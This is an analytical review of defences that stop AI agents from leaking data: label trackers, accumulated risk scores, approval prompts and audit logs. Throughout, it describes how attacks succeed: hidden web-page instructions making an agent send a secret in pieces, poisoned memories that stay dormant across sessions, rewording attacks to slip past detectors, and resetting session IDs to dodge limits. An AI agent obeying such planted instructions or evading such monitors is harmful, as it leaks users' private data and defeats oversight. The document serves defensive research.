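AgentDojo's attackers hide instructions in data. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied people who simply ask an agent for things. In their running example, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. They devised three attacks:

- Emily shares a page for joint work and asks the agent to fill in a section of professional notes.
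- She shares a list of true and false entries about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The entries left on the page are the true ones.
- She emails the agent and asks it to reply only "completed", while a shared page tells it to write out the details there.

The second attack resembles an implicit flow, because the agent reveals the diagnosis without writing it.

The FlowSeal defence labels sensitive records by owner and tracks which ones the agent has read. When the agent tries to write to an unapproved recipient, a separate language model compares those records with the outgoing text and returns "safe" or "blocked". Code outside the agent triggers this check, so Emily can't avoid it by persuading the agent to skip it.

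The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. They compared FlowSeal with a strong prompt-based defence, which tells the agent to check the requester's identity and get the owner's consent before sharing anything.

| Attack | Information leaked with the prompt-based defence | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
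| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The shared-page result also held for two other agent models, with leak rates of 1.9% and 0.6% under FlowSeal. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack leaked 34.7% of the information under another defence and none under FlowSeal.

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary requests, none of which needed private data, against 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. Shim and colleagues separately tested cases where sharing private data was the right thing to do and its owner would agree if asked. FlowSeal delivered the information in only 32.7% of these cases, compared with between 61% and 86% for the other defences.

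They attribute the gap to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often, 0.71 times per run instead of about once. This explains only part of the gap. FlowSeal delivered the information in 46 runs for every 100 consent requests, compared with about 66 for the three versions of the consent-checking prompt, so it seems to lose some legitimate disclosures even after the agent asks.

The researchers also replaced the content checker with fixed answers, which shows how much of FlowSeal's performance comes from labels alone.

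| Content checker | Information leaked (shared-page attack) | Ordinary requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The middle row is close to a pure label rule, under which an agent that has read something private can't send anything to an unapproved recipient. It stopped nearly all leaks but also blocked all the work. The test makes this rule look especially bad because every recipient was unapproved and the owners ignored all requests for permission. Still, FlowSeal's usefulness came from a language model's judgement about content, which comes with no guarantee.

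### How much does accumulated risk contribute?

The systems with session scores also contain many other defences. A low attack success rate for the whole system is therefore weak evidence that the score itself stops attacks, unless the researchers also tested the system without the score.

Li evaluated PRISM on 110 hand-written cases and describes the results as preliminary. The best comparison uses 80 of them, with a small local model as the scanner. In that comparison, PRISM blocked 42 of the 44 attacks (95.5%) and 5 of the 36 legitimate cases (13.9%).

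Without the component that applies fixed rules to tool calls, PRISM blocked only 24 attacks, 18 fewer than with it. The test set also has 18 "tool abuse" cases, which include callers without permission and banned shell commands. Almost all of PRISM's improvement therefore probably came from rules that check one call at a time.

Li lists removing risk accumulation as an important experiment but reports no result for it. Adding the scanner raised the number of blocked attacks from 20 to 24, and some attacks became blockable only after the scanner had raised the session's risk. This indirectly shows that the score has some effect, but a net gain of four hand-written attacks is very little evidence.

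Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry much more thoroughly. Their attacks arrive in malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent installs to help with a task. Across five agents, the attack success rate on a benchmark of 155 cases fell from 33.5–49.7% to 9.1–15.0%. For OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, it fell from 41.8% to 15.0%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the unprotected figures come from the benchmark's own publication and the protected runs leave out cases with technical failures. The benchmark also covers harms other than data theft.

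Accumulated session risk is one of six inputs to ClawSentry's score. In the tests, it counted high-risk events over the past 300 seconds, along with unusually frequent calls. Ten calls to one tool within five seconds set this input to 2. Its weight is 0.25, so it adds

$$0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$$

to the score. That matches the threshold for "medium" risk, while "high" starts at 1.2. A burst of calls can make ClawSentry look more closely but is not enough by itself for a high rating.

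The researchers never tested ClawSentry without this input, but they did remove two other parts, one at a time, on a 60-case sample. The full system let 12.7% of attacks through. That rose to 23.7% without the review of each skill before its first use, and to 19.3% without the memory of denied actions. The 19.3% result is good evidence that remembering a session helps, but this memory is a record of specific refusals, not a running total.

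*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the accumulation of risk itself. Its system, TAS, gives each session a risk budget of 20 points and subtracts each step's risk score. Before a step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs, scores them, and takes a weighted average of roughly the riskiest 5%. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the step and has the agent try something else. After about three failed attempts, it ends the task with a safe reply.

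The table shows results for two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. For the second, it uses the attacks that hide instructions in data.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, undefended | With TAS | Tasks completed, undefended | With TAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 47.5% | 3.9% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 1.4% | 76.9% | 76.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 62.0% | 45.7% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
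| Agent Security Bench, GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 42.3% | 92.0% | 94.8% |

TAS does very well on AgentDojo but much less well on Agent Security Bench, where over 40% of attacks still succeed. GPT-5.2 resists most AgentDojo attacks without a defence, so stopping all of them is a weaker result now than it was for FIDES on GPT-4o. Newer models are still not safe in general, since most Agent Security Bench attacks succeed against undefended GPT-5.2.

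When Pan and colleagues removed the part that carries risk from step to step, attack success on Agent Security Bench rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 42.3% to 50.0%. This is the best evidence in these studies that linking steps stops more attacks than scoring each step individually, and it suggests the added benefit is moderate.

The study also reports a false positive rate of 36.7% and a false negative rate of 3.9% for TAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The first figure is mislabelled. The study defines it as the rate at which a method flags harmless cases as risky, but for every method in the table it equals the share of tasks not completed. Even the undefended agent, which blocks nothing, has a rate of 43.3%. The study doesn't report how many legitimate actions TAS blocked. The 3.9% is the attack success rate.

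A study of chatbots gives a less favourable result for simple scores. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, combined three signals in a weighted average:

- how far a conversation has moved from its opening request
- how much sensitive information it has accumulated
- how much the model's refusals have softened

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. The combined score's AUROC was about 0.60, and the researchers recommend it only as a diagnostic aid.

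One of the signals, accumulated sensitive information, was sometimes higher for harmless conversations about Marie Curie or Alan Turing than for harmful ones about fictional targets, because the harmless conversations mentioned more people and places.

Other detectors did far better on the same kind of problem. A small model that used the course of the conversation reached 0.919 on conversations written by people, even though it was trained on synthetic data. Language models that read the full transcript scored close to 1.0 on synthetic test conversations. The transcripts therefore contain enough information to tell the two kinds apart, and the low figure is a problem with this particular summary. None of these conversations involved tools, so the numbers may not apply to agents.

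### Long sessions and growing labels

TAS's published formula makes it possible to estimate when a score that only adds risk would start to block the vendor-review agent's honest work. The rule-based part of a step's cost is roughly a base value multiplied by factors for the type of action and the destination. Leaving aside adjustments for personal data and the language model's own risk score, the costs are:

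| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read a document | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Send the report to the reviewers | 6 × 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Send the report to an outside address | 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 | 38.9 |

The attacker's email alone would exceed the budget of 20, so TAS would reject it even as the first action of the session, before any risk had accumulated. A legitimate email to a new outside contact would score just as high, so TAS would reject it too.

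The agent can send the legitimate report after a short review of ten documents. After 24 reads, however, it has used 9.6 points, and the remaining 10.4 are not enough to send the same report to the same people. The full system may behave differently because it also uses the language model's score, but any fixed budget will block a legitimate report if the review is long enough.

A risk score that grows with conversation length can do very well in tests but block long honest sessions in real use. Mishra and colleagues found that in one existing collection, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had a single message, so a program that only counted messages would score a perfect 1.0. To avoid this, they made all their own test conversations the same length. PRISM and ClawSentry limit the build-up of risk in long sessions by letting old risk expire.

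With labels, false blocks come from label creep, which depends on what the agent reads, not how much. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user often asks the agent to read a file and do what it requests, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, so the policy refuses the payment and the user's bill goes unpaid. Costa and colleagues describe these failures as intended, since the policy is supposed to stop payment instructions that come from untrusted files.

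Some of this label creep is avoidable. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but GPT-4o fetched the full list of channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so fetching it blocked the rest of the task. A model that made fewer unnecessary calls would have fewer tasks blocked this way.

Databricks's policy for Willison's three conditions has the same weakness, since it blocks the reply to any customer whose ticket requires private data, such as a ticket about a disputed charge.

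For a support team, the false-block rate is therefore roughly the share of honest tickets that need private data. If 300 of every 1,000 honest tickets need an account lookup, the policy blocks 300 legitimate replies. Sinha and colleagues found "no false positives" on the password-reset ticket they tested, but that claim is false for a large part of ordinary support work.

A check on who may read the data would handle the disputed charge better, because customers are entitled to see their own bills. The AgentDojo results offer some support for this. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data went to the wrong person, and the basic labelled agent completed 73% of the travel tasks, compared with 20% of the Slack tasks. The operator would still have to label each billing record with the right customer.

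### One malicious session in 10,000

Benchmarks usually contain about as many attacks as honest tasks, or more. Attacks should be much rarer in normal use, so if a method blocks the same percentage of attacks and of honest tasks as it did in testing, a larger share of what it blocks will be honest work.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and one of them is malicious. Suppose also that its defence catches every attack and wrongly blocks 1% of honest sessions. The expected number of false blocks is

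$$9{,}999 \times 0.01 \approx 100$$

so the company gets about 101 blocked sessions, and only one of them is an attack. More generally, if $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are malicious, $r$ the share of attacks blocked and $f$ the share of honest sessions blocked, the probability that a blocked session is malicious is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table keeps $\pi$ at one in 10,000 and assumes the defence catches every attack.

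| False-block rate | Honest sessions blocked | Chance that a block is a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| 13.9% | About 1,390 | 0.07% |
| 1% | About 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 50% |

The first row uses PRISM's rate from Li's test. This rate is an unfair forecast for PRISM because some of the honest cases were deliberately difficult, such as harmless text full of security vocabulary. The 1% row is closer to ClawSentry's best result. Agents using clean skills completed 98.7% of tasks with ClawSentry and all of them without it, a loss of about three tasks in 230.

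ClawSentry did worse in other tests. Its review of new skills wrongly rejected three or four of 53 clean packages, depending on the model used. In a 60-case test with poisoned skills, it reduced ordinary tasks completed from 19 to 15, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overblocking. They also found that the poisoned skills themselves caused a larger drop, from 30 tasks completed with clean versions to 19.

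The rate of false blocks per session can be much higher than the rate per action. If a defence wrongly blocks 0.1% of actions and a session contains 20 actions, the chance of at least one false block is about 2%, assuming the errors are independent.

Tests this small also can't show that a false-block rate is very low. Even if PRISM had blocked none of its 36 honest cases, its true false-block rate could plausibly have been as high as 8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 honest sessions with no false blocks. A company could collect that many by running a policy in log-only mode, but none of these studies tested nearly that many.

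Many false blocks are predictable, which makes them easier to fix. The Omnigent score blocks the vendor-review report every quarter for the same reason, so the operator can prevent these blocks with one exception for the reviewers' address. Label policies are similarly predictable. Errors by a language model acting as judge are harder to fix with exceptions, because the same request may pass one day and fail the next. Each exception needs care, since an attacker may be able to use it.

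### Asking a person

Many systems ask for approval instead of blocking, which turns those 100 false blocks into 100 prompts. An honest user then loses a minute instead of the whole task. But after approving a hundred harmless requests in a row, a user has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too and may stop reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue.

If the defence flags a share $r$ of attacks and the approver refuses a share $q$ of those, together they stop a share $r \times q$ of all attacks. For example, a defence that flags every attack stops only half of them if the approver notices only half. Lowering the threshold to flag more attacks can reduce the number stopped, because the additional prompts may lower $q$ by a larger proportion than $r$ rises.

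Costa and colleagues prefer fixed policies partly because approval prompts can cause fatigue and expose people to social engineering. In the vendor review, for example, the attacker described the outside address as a compliance archive, and a hurried approver might accept that description as easily as the agent did.

None of these studies measured how real approvers behave. ClawSentry can hold an action for human review, but the tests treated every such action as blocked. This probably overstates how much work ClawSentry would block in practice, since a person would approve some of those actions. FlowSeal's tests used simulated data owners who either ignored every request or agreed when asked. Therefore, $q$ is unknown for all of these systems, and so is the protection that any "ask" policy provides.

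FlowSeal should at least limit the number of prompts, because it prompts the owner only when an outgoing message appears to contain protected data. The vendor-review score would trigger a prompt for every report after the second document, whatever the report contains. People should pay more attention to prompts that are rarer and better justified, but that also needs testing.

### No comparison on the same tasks

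None of these studies runs a session score and a label tracker on the same tasks. Pan and colleagues compared TAS with other agent defences, including tool permissions, firewalls and guard agents, but not with FIDES or CaMeL. Shim and colleagues left out FIDES because it has a different purpose and its code was not compatible with their benchmark. They also wrongly state that FIDES relies on the language model to enforce its policy. FIDES checks labels in ordinary code.

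FIDES and TAS were both tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but their published results are not directly comparable because the test set-ups clearly differed. Without a defence, the agent completed 84% of tasks in the FIDES study and 57% in the TAS study, a larger gap than the one between the two defended agents. With FIDES, the agent completed 50% of tasks, 34 points fewer than without it, and no attacks succeeded. With TAS, the agent completed 63%, nearly 7 points more than without it, and 3.9% of attacks succeeded.

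A fair comparison would run both defences on the same agent and model, with labels that someone assigned before seeing the attacks. It would also test the risk score at several thresholds, because a single threshold gives only one combination of attacks stopped and work blocked, and an operator needs to know whether another threshold would match the label tracker on both.

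## Which leaks does each method miss by design?

Benchmark results depend on which attacks the benchmark contains. Some leaks get past a defence no matter how carefully an operator tunes it, because the defence never records the information needed to detect them. Most of these gaps have known fixes, but these often block some legitimate work.

### Small leaks and secrets sent in pieces

An API key, a code that lets software log in to a service, can be as short as 20 characters. An agent can leak one with a single read and a single request, which is too little activity to trigger a limit on the volume of reads or requests. Adding more points to the risk score for that read helps only if the operator already knows which files contain such secrets.

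Another option is to search outgoing requests for text that looks like a secret. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) show how an attacker can weaken that search. They used the small language model Qwen2.5 7B as an agent that summarises web pages, and put a secret in its context. Each test page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to the attacker's server. The agent contacted the server in 88% of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the leak.

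In half of the runs, the page told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each one separately.

| | Secret sent whole | Secret sent in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any request to the attacker's server | 99% | 77% |
| Runs with sensitive data found in the first request | 96.7% | 26.3% |

The second row shows the reported 73% fall in single-request leakage. Some of that fall happened because the more complicated attack failed more often. Among runs that sent anything, the fall is about 65%. The measure should count any run with sensitive data in the first $k$ requests, so it shouldn't go down as $k$ increases, yet Lan and colleagues report a drop to 15.8% for the first three requests. The 73% is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

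The researchers also tested two content filters, one for telltale words such as "password" and one for random-looking text. No data got out with either filter on. However, they tested the filters only on whole secrets, and the filter for random-looking text ignores short values, so it would miss a secret sent in four-character pieces. A list of permitted web domains also blocked every request, and it would block pieces equally well. An attacker could still get around it by sending the data through a permitted site they had compromised.

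Origin labels should stop secrets from leaking in pieces better than content filters do, because each piece inherits the label of the whole. If the attacker isn't allowed to read a key, the reader check blocks its first four characters just as it would block all 20. Lan and colleagues recommend origin tracking for this reason but did not test it. This protection also depends on the software labelling everything the model derives from the secret. A tracker that searches for exact copies of long values could miss a short piece.

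Splitting a secret across four requests instead of sending it in one keeps the agent well within most rate limits, though the extra requests make a rate rule slightly more likely to trigger.

### Leaks in the first few turns

A risk score that needs several events before it acts can also act too late. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) studied teams of agents that share work in areas such as finance and healthcare. One agent may be entitled to see a client's details while the agent it asks for help is not. They followed 970 honest runs for up to 20 turns and recorded when each protected value was first disclosed in messages, outputs, logs or files.

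| Turns | First disclosures | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6.1% |
| 2–3 | 188 | 60.5% |
| 4–5 | 16 | 5.1% |
| 6–10 | 19 | 6.1% |
| 11–20 | 69 | 22.2% |

A defence that could not act until the fourth turn would be too late for 207 of the 311 disclosures, or 67%. A risk score may act sooner, because an agent can make several tool calls in one turn. The larger problem is that these runs had no attacker, so a score like PRISM's, which rises when text looks suspicious, would have risen little at any point.

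The timing of the peak may depend largely on where the researchers' scripts placed the turns that asked for confirmation. Those turns led to a disclosure 26% of the time, compared with less than 3% for every other kind, and accounted for about 85% of first disclosures. The last ten turns still produced 69 new disclosures, so even a slow defence would have had some to stop.

The remedy is to check the recipient from the first message. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that looks for protected values in each message and disguises or removes those the recipient is not allowed to have. It does not add up earlier events, so it can act on the first turn. RECONS reduced the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3% and left 94.1% of authorised disclosures intact. Removing every sensitive value regardless of recipient left only 20.5% intact.

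### Counting too late and forgetting too soon

A limit can fail if it counts actions only after they finish. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent with a $5,000 cap on transfers requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so the engine allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. Changing one word of the rule in Dogwood makes it add up requests instead. The third request then takes the total over the cap, and the engine denies it.

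The budget rule in AWS's guide adds up requests for `transfer_funds`. A small drawback is that a transfer the engine allows still counts towards the total even if the bank's system then rejects it.

Limiting data by counting requests is harder, because a request contains only the tool's inputs, while the number of customer records is part of the output. A rule that allows 500 records a day may therefore have to count the records in responses, and three simultaneous queries could return 300 records each before the limit took effect. The operator can prevent this if the query tool takes a maximum number of rows as an input, because the rule can then add up the maximums before any data comes back.

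If a score lets old risk expire, or a rule covers only a fixed time window, an attacker can wait until the earlier steps no longer count.

A partial remedy is to keep some evidence for the whole session, as FinHarness does with signs of deception and Omnigent does with its private-data flag. Neither helps if the leak happens in a later session.

### Starting again from zero

Suppose a user runs the vendor-review agent separately for each vendor. Each session opens one document and scores 30 points, so the agent can email every summary without reaching Omnigent's threshold of 50.

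AWS warns that the caller supplies the session ID, so a caller who controls it can reset a limit by starting a new session. AWS says the limit can shape behaviour "within a cooperative session" but is not a security control against a determined caller.

A hijacked agent usually can't reset its limits by changing the session ID. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the application sets the ID on the initial request, and AWS's platform carries it in a signed token that the agent can't alter. The risk is greater when the user is the attacker, or when ordinary use keeps starting new sessions. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, so many honest users will unintentionally reset their limits several times a day.

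The remedy is to give each user one stable session ID, but activity in one task then counts towards the limits on unrelated tasks. The documents an agent reads for a vendor review in the morning could block an email to a caterer in the afternoon. AgentCore also ties the session to the user's authenticated identity, so two people who send the same ID get separate histories, but someone with two accounts would still get two counts.

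When an operator adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends active sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. An operator who tightens a rule in response to suspicious activity therefore loses the counts that the new rule would need. An ordinary rule that forbids all sending would still work in the new sessions, because it doesn't depend on history.

Keeping history across sessions may still not be enough if the detector judges requests by their wording. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested three detectors on 26 attacks, each spread over 20 to 40 sessions. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide. In the original attacks, at least one session looked suspicious on its own. For a second version, another Claude model repeatedly reworded the suspicious sessions to get them past the detector that reads one session at a time, while keeping details such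 as file paths and web addresses.

| What the detector reads | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms in 28 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| Up to 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The first two detectors caught almost 50% fewer attacks when each session was also made to look innocent. Both versions of the attack were spread over sessions, so spreading alone does not explain the drop. The first detector's drop is unsurprising, because the rewording was aimed at it. The full-log detector's drop is more informative, because that detector received every message and still accepted the same cover stories, even though the messages never filled more than 15% of its context window.

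The third detector keeps the messages that depart most from the agent's stated role and carries them from one session to the next. This small memory is a plausible remedy, but 26 attacks are too few to establish how much better it is. Azarafrooz warns that most differences between the detectors could be due to chance. Models from one company also did both the rewording and the judging.

None of the three detectors used labels. Rewording a request doesn't change which file the agent opens, so rewording should work less well against a label tracker, provided its labels carry over from one session to the next.

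### Labels lost in memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, usually as summaries written by a model. If the software saves a summary without its provenance label, the next session treats the text as new. In an example from Azarafrooz, an agent reads a secret setting in one session and summarises it in a weekly digest in another. In a third session, it attaches the digest to a status update and sends it out, with nothing marking the digest as derived from a secret.

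Integrity labels can disappear in the same way. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads an untrusted page and saves a summary of it to memory. The summary may omit the openly malicious wording and any mention of the source, but keep the part that later triggers an action.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such a memory can remain dangerous. It tested an email assistant that had read one hostile email and stored a hidden instruction from it. The instruction had no effect until the user mentioned a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The assistant then emailed the user's message to the attacker.

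After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded up to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% with GPT-5-mini. These rates are for the most vulnerable memory designs, and an automated search had tuned the attacks to each design. After that many sessions, a score that resets each session or a rule that looks back 24 hours would have no record of the original email.

Even a correct label on the memory might not stop this attack, because the private data comes from the user's own message, which FIDES initially labels public. The email would fail the trust check because the memory is untrusted, but it could pass the reader check, and the rule requires it to pass only one of the two. The operator would have to label the user's messages as private or require emails to pass both checks.

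Signing each memory proves who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. But *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that an agent's summary of a hostile page is the agent's own work, so its signature is valid. Their system also records which earlier entries influenced each new one, and gives each link a weight from 0 to 1. A new entry inherits the untrusted label if a chain of links, none weighted below a set threshold, connects it to an outside source.

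The threshold matters more as the chain gets longer. In one of their tests, the weight of the $K$-th link is

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

The first five weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower for chains of five. A lower threshold would presumably also attach the untrusted label to more harmless memories.

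MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack in the main test, while signatures alone stopped one. The test used scripted attacks and made no calls to a real model, so it shows that the mechanism works when the weights are reasonable, but not how often they would be reasonable.

*PerMIT* (2026) avoids estimating influence by keeping the label on an untrusted memory across sessions until the system displays the content and receives a confirmation. The system then saves a trusted copy and leaves the original unchanged. The protection depends on that confirmation, so approval fatigue is a risk here too if a person does the confirming.

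Das and colleagues tested four defences for agents' memory. In most set-ups, the defences reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 5%, and the strictest stopped every attack. However, the amount of useful work lost varied widely, and for some tasks the loss could be too great for the defences to be practical.

Current defences typically check a memory when the agent writes it and never reassess it, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026). The survey recommends borrowing expiry dates, version histories and rollback from databases. Rollback would help when somebody discovers months later that a source was hostile, but removing everything derived from that source also requires derivation links like MemLineage's.

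### Wrong and missing labels

A label tracker enforces whatever labels it receives. Shim and colleagues explain that in FlowSeal, the owner of the data can register it by hand, or software can infer the labels from sources such as contact lists and file permissions. Inferred labels repeat any mistakes in those sources. If somebody has given the whole company access to a price list that only procurement should see, the tracker will let the agent send it to the whole company.

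The RECONS results suggest that missing labels can be the main weakness. Of the remaining unauthorised disclosures, 95.5% involved values that the detector had failed to recognise as protected, so better rules about recipients would not have prevented them.

*APPA* (2026) handles missing labels by refusing an action if a check depends on a source whose label is unknown. Operators can add tools without labelling them first, and any action that passes with some labels missing would also have passed with a complete set. If the vendor documents had no labels, this default would block the attacker's email, but it would also block the honest report until somebody labelled the documents.

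That guarantee doesn't cover labels that are present but wrong. For those, an operator needs a second control that doesn't rely on the same label, such as a fixed list of recipients.

### Channels outside the record

Both methods can only act on events they receive, and AWS's policies only receive calls that go through its gateway. If a request passes through equipment that the company runs itself, AWS requires the company to write code that forwards the session's token. Temporal policies also don't follow a session across AWS accounts or regions.

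Data can also enter through a channel that the tracker doesn't record. In the *Silent Egress* tests, the hostile text arrived in a preview that the software fetched automatically when a message contained a link. A tracker that labels only the results of the model's own tool calls would leave that text unlabelled and might treat it as part of the user's trusted message.

Teams of agents have more channels to monitor. Ogundoyin and Ikram found 339 first disclosures when they monitored every channel. When they excluded tool traffic and shared memory, they found 311, so 28 disclosures (8%) appeared only there. AgentLeak, an earlier study they cite, found that auditing only the final output missed 41.7% of violations.

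Even when a channel is recorded, the recipient may be unknown. Of the seven channels in Ogundoyin and Ikram's study, only messages between agents and reads from shared memory included a recipient. Log files and saved documents did not, so a reader check would have no recipient to compare with the label. The safe default is to treat an unknown recipient as unauthorised.

The remedy for unrecorded routes is to block them by default at a lower level that the agent cannot bypass. A network allowlist does this for web requests, and Tether monitors the files and network addresses that each command touches. Some routes are hard to close completely. Lan and colleagues tested only web requests, not leaks through domain name lookups or the timing of the agent's actions.

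### Influence that leaves no copied data

An attacker can change what an agent does without supplying any of the data it sends. Suppose the planted line in the runbook contains no address but tells the agent to attach the full price lists when it thanks the vendors for taking part. The agent takes the addresses from the company's directory and the prices from the internal drive. A rule that permits only directory addresses would allow the emails, and a search for copied text would find nothing in them from the runbook.

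Labels can still stop this leak if they cover the agent's decisions as well as the values it handles. The basic version of FIDES labels both, so its trust check would block the email, though this approach causes the usual label creep. The reader check would also stop vendor A from receiving vendor B's prices. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tries to detect hidden influence more precisely and includes 40 test cases in which untrusted data affects only the agent's choices.

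A secret can also leak by influencing what the agent does, for example if the agent requests a callback only after reading a positive recommendation. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for this in 244 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair differed only in the secret, and neither disclosed it. They trained a classifier to tell the two runs apart from 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as the number of tool calls. It was right 50.2% of the time after one turn, 56.6% after five and 50.0% after 20, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. They attribute the rise at five turns to having always generated the same member of each pair first.

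Honest agents therefore leaked little or nothing through these features. The defence against a hijacked agent that signals deliberately is still non-interference, which requires limits on tools.

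## After a leak, what do the stored records show?

After a leak, an investigator has to work from whatever the software stored. Omnigent's risk score needs only one number per session, but the program that updates it receives the agent's tool calls and their results, so it could also log each one. How much an investigator can find out depends more on whether anyone kept those calls and results than on whether the defence uses a score.

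### Decision state and logs

Omnigent stores a policy's state for use in that policy's next decision. Zaharia and colleagues explain that the variables holding this state are visible only to that policy. A log, by contrast, needs to outlast the session and be readable by people who did not write the policy.

Storing events instead of a number doesn't automatically produce such a log. The history AWS's AgentCore keeps for its temporal policies covers one session at a time. For a separate record, operators have to turn on gateway traces. AWS lists three trace fields specific to temporal policies: how long the evaluation took, whether it ran, and the exact time of the event. None of these shows whether a temporal rule decided the outcome, so an investigator would need other records to learn why the engine allowed an email.

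### Five records of the vendor-review leak

Suppose the operator of the vendor-review agent had set the threshold at 70 instead of 50. The score reaches only 60, so the email with the pricing terms goes to the attacker, and somebody notices a month later. An investigator wants to know which data left, where it came from, what caused the agent to send it, and who authorised the action.

If only the final score remains, the investigator can work out that the agent read documents twice, since each read adds 30 points, but not which documents it read. With 200 documents on the drive, the agent could have opened any of 19,900 pairs, or any one of the 200 documents twice. The score also doesn't show that the agent sent an email, because sending adds no points.

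A log of the score's increments would narrow the search to the two vendor documents, if each entry included the document's name. But the log would omit `read_runbook`, where the planted line came in, and `send_report`, where the prices went out, because neither changed the score. The operator could fix this by also logging events worth zero points, which would turn the list of increments into an event log.

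A full event log contains the inputs and results of every call. The investigator can read the email, search the earlier results for the recipient's address, and find it in the final step of the runbook. The prices in the email match those in the vendor documents. This is strong evidence of the cause, but still an inference from matching text. If the attacker had also put the address in a vendor document, the log would show two possible sources for it. If the model had written that one vendor charges "about a fifth more" than the other, a text search would not match that phrase to the prices in the vendor documents.

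To tell whether anyone authorised the outside copy, investigators need a log that includes the conversation. The user's request would show that somebody asked for a vendor review. If the log contains no approval for the copy, that suggests nobody approved it, but only when the software would have logged an approval.

Labels on the sent message would show that it contained data restricted to procurement staff and that untrusted content may have influenced it. If the integrity label lists possible writers, as in the set version of FIDES, it would list every wiki editor and both vendors as suspects. The list would be the same if the planted line had been in a vendor document.

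A provenance graph like Agent-Sentry's would link the email's recipient to the runbook and its body to both vendor documents. If those links are right, the investigator can see where the data came from without a search, even if the prices were reworded. But the links explain the email's contents better than the decision to send it. And if the software can't tell which inputs affected the email, it has to link the email to everything the model had read, which leaves the investigator with the same inputs to check as the event log does.

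| Record | Which data left? | Where did it come from? | What caused the agent to send it? | Who authorised it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | Unknown | Two unknown document reads | Unknown | Unknown |
| Score with increments | Unknown | Two named documents, as suspects | Unknown | Unknown |
| Full event log | The text of the email | Both documents, by matching text | The planted line, by matching the address | The user's request and any approvals, if logged |
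| Labels on the message | Something restricted to procurement | Any source with a compatible label | Possibly something untrusted | Unknown |
| Provenance graph | The text, if the graph stores it | Both documents | The runbook, which supplied the address | The user's request and any approvals, if included |

For this leak the event log is enough, mainly because the address passed through the agent unchanged.

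### What a usable record contains

Dogwood defines three kinds of event for each tool. According to AWS's guide, a request event holds the tool's inputs, and a response event holds its inputs and outputs. An error event holds the inputs of a call that the engine denied or the tool failed to complete, so the event type alone doesn't show which happened. All three also include the requester's identity, the resource, a request ID and a session ID.

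In the vendor review, the attacker's address would appear in the output of `read_runbook` and again in the input of `send_report`. No field links the two, so the investigator has to look for the match. The model wrote the summary without calling a tool, so that step produces no event. The user's request doesn't produce one either.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds these missing parts. It extends W3C PROV, a standard for describing how data was produced, which has classes for data, activities, and the people or software responsible for them. The table applies the main additions to the vendor review.

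| PROV-AGENT class | Vendor-review example |
|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | The vendor-review agent |
| `AgentTool` | One run of `send_report` |
| `AIModelInvocation` | One call to the language model |
| `Prompt` | The text the model received, including the user's request and the runbook |
| `ResponseData` | The text the model returned, such as the summary |

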